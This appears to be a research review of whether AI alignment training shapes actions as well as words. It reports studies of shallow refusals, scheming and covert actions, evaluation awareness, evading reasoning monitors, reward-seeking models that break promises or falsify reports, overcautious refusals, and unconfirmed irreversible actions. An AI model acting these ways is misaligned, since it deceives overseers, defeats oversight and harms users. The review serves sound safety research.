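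Telling the model to be generous raised its giving to only 49.1 percent, but telling it to be selfish lowered it to 22.1 percent. In an older study, *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023), GPT models assigned selfish or competitive roles consistently gave nothing. Instructions about character can therefore change choices as well as self-descriptions, at least when the choice clearly involves the trait in the instructions. The link between an agreeable character and sycophancy is much less direct.

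Zhang and colleagues also found internal features that differed between the generous and selfish roles. When they shifted these features toward the generous role in the model without any role, it invested 43.2 percent of its money in a trust game instead of 16.4 percent. When they shifted them toward the selfish role, it invested 2.8 percent. Giving in one game and trusting in another evidently share some internal cause, as we would expect on the persona view. The researchers didn't check whether the same features also change how the model describes itself.

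Giving also depends on how much a model reasons before it decides. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared models with and without reasoning in one-shot games.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Share given in the dictator game | Contributed to a public good |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 100% → 2% |
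| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49% → 28% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → same model with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 99% → 93% |

The first three rows compare different models, so other differences in training could contribute. But when Li and Shirado had GPT-4o work through 15 steps before deciding, its contribution rate fell from 96 percent to 33 percent. No training took place between the two conditions, so the same model can be generous when it answers immediately and much less so when it thinks first. A questionnaire that it answers immediately might describe only the choices it makes without thinking first. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in at least one case the last step was to ensure self-interest, which may have contributed to the drop.

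A model can give more when it is set to reason more. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a 15-round public goods game in which seven copies of a model could join an institution that let them reward and punish each other. Copies of Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 of their 20 tokens per round, close to the 18.3 people contributed in a similar experiment. GPT-4o contributed 13.7 and the reasoning model o1-mini only 5.4. But another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting, 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest.

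These models are now old, but recent ones still differ widely. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 percent, compared with about 37 percent for people. Models that cooperated more didn't demand less when bargaining, so even one form of generous conduct is weak evidence of another.

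### Comparison with human play

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 open models against published results from human experiments. In a ten-round public goods game, people start by contributing about half of their money and give less as the game goes on. Eight of the 11 models with usable results contributed close to the human figure in the first round, but none matched human contributions by the end of the game. No model's average cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma fell within the human range either.

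People also cooperate more when they will meet the same partner again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent of the time when partners changed. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Phi cooperated more when partners changed. A model that always cooperates would look very generous in a one-shot test, but the test would not show how it responds to a partner.

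Bin Tareaf also changed details that should make no difference to the game. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points. Such extreme cases were rare. Presenting the same information differently shifted behavior in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the information itself, for example with a new role or a moral framing, did so in 56 of 111. But one extreme case among a few dozen models can distort a correlation between questionnaires and games, so a study that uses a single version of each game may measure the effect of option order as well as the model's generosity.

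## What shallow alignment means for words and actions

Researchers often call current alignment "shallow", which can sound like another way of saying that models voice good values without acting on them. But they use the word for three separate claims, which would mean different things for the model that shares a budget:

| Claim | What it would mean for fair sharing |
|---|---|
| Training changes mainly the first few tokens of a reply | The model learns to open with "A fair split would be" and writes the rest much as the base model would after those words |
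| Training mostly selects a style for what the base model already knows | The base model could already describe and make a fair split, and training gets it to do so as an assistant |
| Values hold only in familiar contexts | The model shares fairly in situations like those in its training, but not in others |

A model can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. For example, it might be fair only when it divides bonuses, but show that fairness throughout a long reply.

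### Style and familiar contexts

The idea that alignment mainly changes a model's style is called the superficial alignment hypothesis. Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023, when they turned a base model into a good assistant with only 1,000 examples. They argued that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. Critics, including Lambert, reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving with training on far more examples.

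The dispute is partly about what "knowledge" means. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces the term with a measure, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it can use the model's weights. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough to get strong performance from a pre-trained model. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) uses a narrower test, counting knowledge as superficial only if a simple change to the final choice of tokens can reproduce it. Such knowledge accounted for a large part of alignment, but not the parts related to reasoning and the use of context.

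Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't imply that training changes words more than actions. Choosing between two things a model can already do takes very little information. For example, a single bit is enough to choose between paying out half the budget and paying out a third. The persona view rests on a similar idea, but it implies that words and conduct should change together.

The claim about familiar contexts is the same as the coverage argument, and a recent study of small agents gives a clear example. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B as an office assistant with 18 tools. The training examples showed it asking for confirmation before any irreversible action, such as deleting an event or sending an email. Across three sets of test tasks, violations of this and related safety rules fell by about three quarters. But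 in one of those sets, which used an online shop with tools that were new to the model, the fine-tuned model placed orders, canceled them or issued refunds without confirmation 24 times, compared with 7 for the original model.

The model broke the confirmation rule even though the system prompt stated it. Labeling each tool's effects and varying the tools' names during training reduced violations only from 24 to 19. Three other small models also broke the rule more often in the shop after training, but before training they had completed so few tasks there that they had little opportunity to break it.

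### The first few tokens

The claim about first tokens comes mainly from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, 96.1 percent of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

To find out where tuning had changed the model, they compared it with its base model one position at a time. Both models read the same request and the same partial reply, and each assigns a probability to every possible next token. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

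divergence = sum over possible next tokens of p(tuned) × log(p(tuned) / p(base))

Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer. If the base model gives the refusal token a probability of 10 percent and the tuned model gives it 89 percent, the divergence is 0.89 × ln(0.89/0.10) + 0.11 × ln(0.11/0.90), or about 1.71. If the base model gives a later token 95 percent and the tuned model gives it 96.7 percent, the divergence is about 0.003.

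Qi and colleagues measured how much the tuned models' predictions diverged from the base models' at each token of prepared harmful answers to 330 requests. For both Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the tuned models predicted its continuation much as the base models did.

They also tried the reverse, giving base models the first words of a refusal and letting them write the rest. The table shows how often the replies were harmful.

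| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base model | Gemma-7B base model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The base models rarely started a refusal, but they could evidently finish one once it was started. Training could therefore make them look safe just by teaching them to start refusals.

Both stages of ordinary training permit this shortcut. In supervised fine-tuning, people write examples of good replies, and no one naturally writes half of a harmful answer followed by a refusal. In RLHF, the model is rewarded for its own replies, so once it always opens with a refusal, it never produces the harmful beginnings from which it could learn to recover. Neither stage therefore covers how to continue a reply that has started harmfully.

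These models are now old, and comparing a base model with a finished chat model does not separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of preference training. But a different group, Qi, Qiu and colleagues, found a similar pattern in preference data itself. *Shallow Preference Signals* reports that the difference between preferred and rejected responses often lies in their early tokens.

### Why later tokens change so little

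Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, attribute the pattern to a base model's confidence in continuing what it has begun. The higher the probability the model already assigns to a token, the less effect training on that token has.

For example, suppose the training reply is the two-token refusal "cannot help", and each token has only one alternative. The base model gives "cannot" a probability of 10 percent, but once it has written "cannot", it gives "help" 95 percent. A model turns a score for each token into a probability, and the gradient of the training loss (its slope) determines how much a training step changes those scores. For the correct token, the size of the gradient is

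1 − probability of the correct token

This is 0.9 for "cannot" and 0.05 for "help", so the first token gets 18 times as strong a training signal. With a learning rate of 1, each step raises the correct token's score by this amount and lowers the alternative's by the same amount:

| Training steps | Probability of "cannot" | Probability of "help" after "cannot" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 40% | 95.5% |
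| 5 | 89% | 96.7% |

The training reply contained both words, but nearly all of the change was in the first. DPO behaves similarly at the start of training. It also subtracts the gradient of the rejected response and scales both gradients by the same factor, so tokens the model already predicts confidently still contribute little.

The example lets the two tokens change separately, whereas in a real model they share parameters, so an update meant for "cannot" could also change what follows. Lyu and colleagues address this by showing that confident predictions are hard to move. If the model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, its predictions change by less than

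C × √(2ε)

per unit of change in the parameters, where C limits how strongly the parameters affect the scores. This also covers harmful text that training on refusals never includes, as long as the base model would continue it confidently.

That condition holds only loosely. When Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama base models on refusals and harmful answers, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but leveled off at around 50 percent. They argue that this is high for ordinary language, because many wordings can continue the same thought. That reasonably describes the models, but the theorem depends on the probability of the exact token. With ε at 0.5, the limit is C, which every possible set of predictions satisfies, so the theorem no longer shows that later tokens are harder to change.

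The proof also assumes that the total amount of training is small, since more steps require a lower learning rate. It covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but not reinforcement learning with a reward model. The argument offers an explanation for the pattern but doesn't prove that real training must produce it.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives an explanation of shallow alignment under reinforcement learning that doesn't depend on confidence. The choice of a token provides a training signal only if it changes how harmful the finished response is likely to be. If a reply that starts with "I cannot" will be harmless whichever word comes next, the next word doesn't affect the reward and gets no training signal. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the point after which nothing can change the outcome.

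### Can a few tokens change conduct?

Shallow refusals seem especially fragile in an agent, because its turn can start with a tool call instead of a sentence. A model that has learned to begin with "I cannot" in chat may never reach the point where it would write those words. Where Nawal and colleagues found a written refusal alongside a harmful call, the model had written the refusal after making the call. Gupta and colleagues found that the internal refusal signal was weaker in most models when tools were available, which fits this account.

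The model chooses between a refusal and a tool call at the same position, where the probabilities must add up to 100 percent. If training raises the probability of a refusal opening from 10 to 89 percent, at most 11 percent remains for a tool call. Shallow training could therefore prevent harmful calls very effectively, if it also makes refusal openings more likely when the model has tools.

Nawal and colleagues trained models to refuse in plain text, using 80 refusals and 80 harmless exchanges with no tool calls. The effect on tool calls varied widely. The rate of harmful calls fell by 19.6 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 54.8 for Hermes-3 and 61.5 for Mistral-Nemo-12B, and all three still used the tool for at least 94.9 percent of harmless requests. The other four results were less useful because two models stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests, a third called it less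 often for them, and the fourth began repeating tool-call tokens.

Training on written phrases can also suppress actions that no one objects to. Kovalenko and Redchych first trained their office agent on public data that included about 780 examples with phrases like "I don't have access to tools". On a standard test of 400 simple requests that each needed a tool call, the original model made a call every time. The trained model made no call on 374 of them, and in 255 of those cases it wrote that it lacked a tool it had just been given. Removing such examples from the training data fixed the problem, which the researchers' own test tasks had not revealed.

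The number of tokens that change is therefore a poor measure of how much behavior changes. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 tokens while managing the shared budget, and one token determines whether it pays the other team 50 or 33 percent. If training raises the probability of the fair payment from 10 to 89 percent and changes nothing else, 99.9 percent of the tokens are unaffected, but the average payment rises from 34.7 to 48.1 percent.

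Similarly, reinforcement learning can greatly improve how well models solve math problems while barely changing most of their token predictions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared models' predictions on competition problems before and after such training. The predictions barely changed at more than 83 percent of token positions with one training method, and at more than 98 percent with another.

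An agent's tasks also take many turns, so small probabilities can matter more. If an agent has a 5 percent chance of taking a harmful step at each of 20 turns, the chance that it takes at least one is 64 percent. But if the harm requires the agent's cooperation at every turn, and the agent has a 10 percent chance of refusing at each, it will refuse at some point 88 percent of the time. Both figures assume that the turns are independent, and they are too high in practice because models tend to continue what they have begun.

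New turns might interrupt that tendency. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models began refusing again when the researchers inserted the marker that opens an assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful reply. Agents typically see such a marker at the start of each turn, so each turn may give them another chance to refuse. Even so, the search agents that Yang and colleagues tested often followed one harmful search with several more.

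Much of an agent's tool call is predictable formatting, but the amount in a payment is not, so it can receive a strong training signal even if it comes late. On Young's account of shallow training, the amount gets a signal only if it affects the reward, as it would if raters saw the payment itself. Token shallowness is therefore not in itself a reason to expect a model to speak well but act badly, because the result depends on what the feedback covers.

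### Training for deeper refusals

Researchers have tried to extend the effect of safety training further into a reply, mostly to make refusals more reliable. Qi and colleagues used "recovery examples", in which a reply begins with part of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary conversations and 256 sets, each containing a request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the refusal came first, and otherwise it followed between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer.

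Retraining made the model diverge much more from the base model at later positions. When a reply already contained 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued with harmful content 57 percent of the time, and the retrained model did so 4.5 percent of the time. The retrained model scored slightly lower on a test of general helpfulness, at 49.5 percent compared with 51.8 percent for the original.

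Models seem to recover best from harmful text at the positions in a reply that their training covered. Lyu and colleagues tested three versions of the same Llama model by inserting harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens into the middle of a refusal. The version trained on ordinary refusals continued the harmful content 77 to 86 percent of the time. The rate was 18 to 34 percent for the version trained to recover only at the start of a reply, and 3 to 6 percent for the version trained on the most difficult of several randomly chosen positions.

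Other methods change the order of training or the model's internal activity. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains in stages and measures how much less likely each token of an unsafe answer becomes. Between positions 20 and 100, tokens became about 8,100 times less likely, compared with 27 times for the baseline method (average log reductions of 9.0 and 3.3). *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) randomly removes the internal refusal signal during training so that the model has to learn to refuse without it.

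Young proposes penalizing a model for failing to return to a refusal at any position. Past the harm horizon, a model that responds optimally to a penalty of strength β multiplies its odds of recovering by e^β. With β = 3, a 1 percent chance of recovery would become about 17 percent. A larger penalty would raise the chance further but also move the model further from its original behavior.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in *ShallowDefend*. They trained models to assess the user's intent, then write a short, explicit decision to comply or refuse before replying. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct decisions, as checked by a simple rule. In conversations where a harmful purpose emerged over several turns, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9 to 90.4 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1 to 93.4 percent for Qwen3-8B. The models also became overcautious.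 On one set of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, Llama's refusals rose from 10.0 to 20.4 percent.

In this method, training changed the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most strongly around the decision, and then had a shrinking effect over the course of the reply. Replacing the written decision could make the reply safer or less safe. Training on only the tokens up to the decision still improved the replies that followed. This is good evidence that a short piece of text can strongly affect a much longer one, although the longer text was still a chat reply rather than an action.

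Qi and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues all ran their tests in chat, so their results don't show whether training for deeper refusals improves an agent's conduct. In the closest result for agents, Hahm and colleagues made agents refuse far more harmful web tasks by starting their responses with a sentence about ethics. This suggests the opening of a response can govern an agent's actions too, but they added the sentence while the agent was running rather than training the agent to recover. Training with reasons, which reduced misconduct in Claude models, may also work partly by changing more of the response than its opening, but only a token-by-token comparison could confirm this.

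A direct test would be to train an agent to recover after a harmful tool call instead of after a harmful sentence. For example, if it had already sent the other team too little, it would have to notice the mistake and correct the payment, because saying "I cannot" wouldn't change the amount sent.

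## Whether rewarding actions closes the gap

If agents misbehave because raters judged only what models wrote, developers should be able to fix this by rewarding what agents do. This sometimes works, as with the search agents in *SafeSearch*. But actions are harder to reward than chat replies, because one judgment must cover many decisions and the grader usually sees only part of what happened.

### One judgment for many decisions

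Preference training can compare the whole trajectories of two attempts at a task, much as the 2017 robot experiments compared short clips. In the DPO version, each attempt's score is a total over everything the agent wrote, across all of its turns:

trajectory score = β × sum over the agent's tokens of log(probability now / probability at the start)

The sum leaves out user messages and tool results, because the agent didn't write them. The loss depends only on the difference between the two totals, so it carries no information about which decision made one attempt better. A polite greeting in the preferred attempt gets the same weight as a fair payment. Reinforcement learning that gives a trajectory a single score has the same problem, which researchers call credit assignment.

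Suppose the agent that manages the shared budget makes 20 decisions per attempt, including the payment. Each decision is equally likely to be good or bad, and the rater prefers the attempt with more good decisions, choosing at random if they tie. When one attempt includes a fair payment and the other an unfair one, the rater picks the attempt with the fair payment only about 63 percent of the time. In the other 37 percent, training makes the unfair payment more likely because it came with better work elsewhere. Over many comparisons, training still favors the fair payment, but the net signal is only a quarter of what it would be if raters compared payments alone. With 100 decisions per attempt, the rater picks the attempt with the fair payment only 56 percent of the time.

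Raters could instead score each step separately, but they would often have to guess what the agent does next, which is the problem Dandekar and colleagues described.

### Training one agent to work like another

In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether comparisons of whole trajectories can change how an agent works. They defined 23 habits, such as when an agent asks the user questions, whether it searches the web and whether it states its assumptions. An AI judge labeled each trajectory on every habit. The researchers measured the similarity of two agents as 1 minus the average distance between their label frequencies across the habits. For example, if a habit has two labels and one agent gets the first 70 percent of the time while the other gets it 40 percent of the time, their distance on that habit is 0.3.

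The researchers tried to make Google's Gemma 4 12B work more like Claude Opus 5, the model least similar to it. Each model attempted 86 everyday tasks three times. The researchers paired every Opus attempt with every Gemma attempt at the same task, producing 774 comparisons, and used DPO to train Gemma to favor the Opus attempt in each. They trained a separate copy of Gemma to imitate the Opus attempts through supervised fine-tuning. The table shows the results on 17 new tasks.

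| Model | Similarity to Claude Opus 5 | Similarity to the original Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.604 | 1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.601 | 0.908 |
| After DPO | 0.607 | 0.932 |

Neither fine-tuning nor DPO significantly changed the agent's similarity to Opus (p = 0.89 and 0.86, respectively). The 95 percent interval for the effect of DPO ran from −0.031 to 0.037, and even its upper end would close less than a tenth of the distance to Opus. The comparisons used for DPO included every tool call, but the agent's habits barely changed.

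This may be partly because DPO made only 75 updates, and only to a small set of added parameters. The way DPO adds up log ratios across tokens may also matter. Suppose each attempt contains 2,000 tokens. If training makes every token of the Opus attempt 1 percent more likely and every token of the Gemma attempt 1 percent less likely, the two sums differ by about 40. With β at 0.1, as in this experiment, the Bradley-Terry formula then gives the Opus attempt a 98 percent chance of winning, so more training on that pair would barely change the model. But a 1 percent change in each token's probability would hardly affect what the agent does.

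The pairs also differed in every way that Opus and Gemma differ, including wording. Google DeepMind's successful DPO experiment used pairs meant to differ in only one trait, which makes credit assignment much easier. How narrowly the pairs differ may therefore matter more than whether they include actions.

Song and colleagues also asked 14 models to describe their own habits. A model's most frequent answer about a habit matched its most common behavior for 51 percent of the 23 habits, compared with 33 percent for random answers. Instructions changed some habits but not others. When the researchers told the original Gemma to use decorative symbols heavily, it did so in 97 percent of trajectories, up from 3 percent. An instruction about how to handle missing information had no effect.

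### Training against covert actions

The best evidence that developers can train agents to act better comes from a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training versions of the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, which are deliberate attempts to withhold or distort information that matters to the task, for example by pretending to have finished it.

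Different researchers built the tests and the training tasks, so that good results would require the models to generalize. The tests for covert actions included more than 180 environments.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions by o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions by o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer, although a few serious failures remained. Deception in chats fell by only about half. If training always changed words more than actions, deception in chats should have fallen more than covert actions did. But OpenAI measured the two differently and warns against comparing them directly.

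Besides giving feedback on actions, the training taught the models to read a written specification and reason about it before acting. The specification bans covert actions and strategic deception, requires the model to report violations, and rules out excuses such as a greater good. In new situations, the models quoted these principles in their reasoning. This training resembles the training with fuller ethical reasoning that worked for Claude, so its results can't show what rewarding actions alone would achieve.

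A more serious complication is that the models often recognized that they were being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed signs of this recognition from a model's reasoning, and decreased when they added them. Recognition became more common after the anti-scheming training, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. Ordinary reinforcement learning for other skills also made recognition more common, so developers can't avoid the problem just by leaving out the anti-scheming stage.

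### Removing harmful actions from the training data

A developer could also inspect an agent's training data and delete every harmful action. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* tested this with Llama 3.3 70B. Each training set had about 1,000 synthetic trajectories containing only tool calls and their results. In one example, an agent analyzing students' work also lowered the priority of an unrelated program on the same computer. For the filtered set, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash removed harmful steps like this and kept the rest. Other sets were harmless from the start.

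The study then used one of Anthropic's misconduct scenarios, in which an agent can leak confidential information.

| Training data | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 4.6% |
| Public examples of tool use | 7.3% |
| Harmless trajectories written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless trajectories written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmful trajectories with the harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
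| Harmful trajectories | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. The study calls this "phantom transfer" and suggests that the tendency to misbehave was spread across each trajectory, perhaps in the choice or order of the remaining tool calls. A rater who approved every action in the filtered set would still have approved data that made the agent worse.

More than half of the increase also appeared with Gemini's harmless trajectories. That part is similar to what Hahm and colleagues found when they trained agents on ordinary tasks, and it can be explained without any hidden trace of bad intent. Only the remaining nine points are a difference between the filtered trajectories and those that were harmless from the start. The confidence intervals for the two rates don't overlap, but each rate comes from 1,000 runs of a single prompt, and another prompt might give different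 results. Blackmail was rare in every version, at 2.6 percent or less, and separate tests for scheming found none.

These models learned by imitation, and the study's findings don't cover reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent usually learns from its own attempts, so it doesn't pick up a second model's tendencies. But rewarding only the attempts in which a grader finds no violation also filters them, and this filter could fail in the same way if the grader checks only individual actions.

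### When the grader sees only part of the work

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training as selection that depends on how often each action earns a reward in each situation. Automated graders often check only one thing. If that is whether the agent completed its task, completing it earns the reward every time, even when a person would have wanted the agent to stop.

Conduct that the grader can't see may change anyway if it tends to occur together with something the grader rewards. Evolutionary biologists describe such effects with the Price equation. In its simplest form, when selection is proportional to reward, it gives

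change in how common a trait is = covariance of the trait and the reward / average reward

Suppose half of an agent's trajectories include a fair payment, but the grader reads only the final report. It gives 1 point to a report that describes the payment as fair and 0.5 to any other. The agent describes unfair payments as fair 80 percent of the time, to cover them up, but describes fair payments as fair only 60 percent of the time, because it sees less need to mention them. The average rewards are 0.9 for unfair payments and 0.8 for fair ones. The covariance between fair payment and reward is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.9), or −0.025, and the average reward is 0.85, so one round of selection lowers the share of fair payments from 50 to about 47 percent. If the two rates were reversed, the share would rise to about 53 percent.

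*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation during reinforcement learning on small language models. The researchers varied how common a trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with the reward. Traits became more common when they correlated positively with the reward and less common when they correlated negatively. The equation's predictions closely matched these changes. A trait that never appeared in the model's responses couldn't become more common, whatever its correlation with the reward.

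The persona view implies that fair payments and well-rewarded reports usually occur together. Researchers could check this by measuring the correlation before training begins.

A study at Anthropic shows how an agent's account of its work can improve faster than the work itself. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviors. They first scored each investigation separately, by how concerning its findings were in one version and as pass or fail in another. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established.

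They then had an AI judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario. This worked better, and the final auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers also had to include models with nothing to hide to keep the auditor from raising too many false alarms. So comparisons can reward real work by an agent, but here they required a closely matched alternative and examples in which the right answer was to find nothing.

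### Models that side with the grader

An agent might also learn to predict what its grader will reward and do that. This strategy is hard to detect because the agent behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow their grader or OpenAI's leadership by changing what the models believed each wanted. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on synthetic documents stating that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs, while the leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents stating the reverse. The first copy should be less honest than the second if the model follows its grader, and more honest if it follows the leadership.

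In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, but it needs the tool to finish the task. The researchers tested early and late versions of o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
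|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader would reward. An evaluator who tested only the copy that broke 9 percent of its promises might have judged it fairly trustworthy. Højmark and colleagues' *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports a similar pattern in a test where the model could avoid negative consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

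The effect also appeared when nothing ethical was at stake. The researchers taught models that graders and users preferred different coding styles, such as two equivalent ways of writing a loop. On average across 14 coding tests, the o3 versions increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on, while their preferences among other authorities changed little. A version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests showed a difference of 86 points on one such style, compared with 33 points for the original model.

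These results don't show how the released o3 behaves, since it had further training. The trend was also stronger in some tests than in others, and it may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, in which the effect did not appear. This suggests that rewarding actions doesn't always produce the tendency, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the original result.

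Where the tendency exists, Højmark and colleagues expect it to be hard to remove. Punishing a broken promise may teach the model only that this grader cares about promises. More varied training tasks are the natural remedy if training covered too few situations, but they won't help if the model correctly guesses what each grader wants. They also cite evidence that alignment training generalized significantly worse when a model was more aware of its graders during training.

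More varied training environments could even make matters worse. Suppose training includes 1,000 tasks. A trick that works in only one environment can earn rewards on about 100 tasks if they come from 10 environments, but on only about 10 if they come from 100. Working out what the grader rewards could help on all 1,000 either way, so variety gives it an advantage over the narrow tricks. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model with this property, in which enough variety can always make reasoning about reward take over. The less likely such reasoning is at the start, the more variety this takes.

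*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a more general way to study these effects. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper also predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Training agents on fewer kinds of task would leave more situations uncovered, so the prediction isn't a reason to narrow training. But wider coverage and better motives are separate goals, and good scores across many environments can't establish that an agent has better motives.

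### Fewer improper actions but more omissions

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

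If training always improved words more than actions, we would expect the opposite. The result is easier to explain if training improves whatever graders check. A program can search a record of tool calls for improper ones, but to notice that a response didn't mention that a file was missing, a grader needs evidence that it was. But OpenAI compared two finished models, so we can't tell from the results which part of the training caused either change.

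Because of these omissions, a user may also rely on incomplete work without knowing that a file was missing. The omissions would count as covert actions under the anti-scheming research's definition only if the model left the information out deliberately. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so the model can evidently report such obstacles when told to.

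The improvement in actions is uncertain too. The model's system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated than its predecessor did, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If it behaved well in the simulated workplace partly because it detected the simulation, it may take more improper actions in a real workplace.
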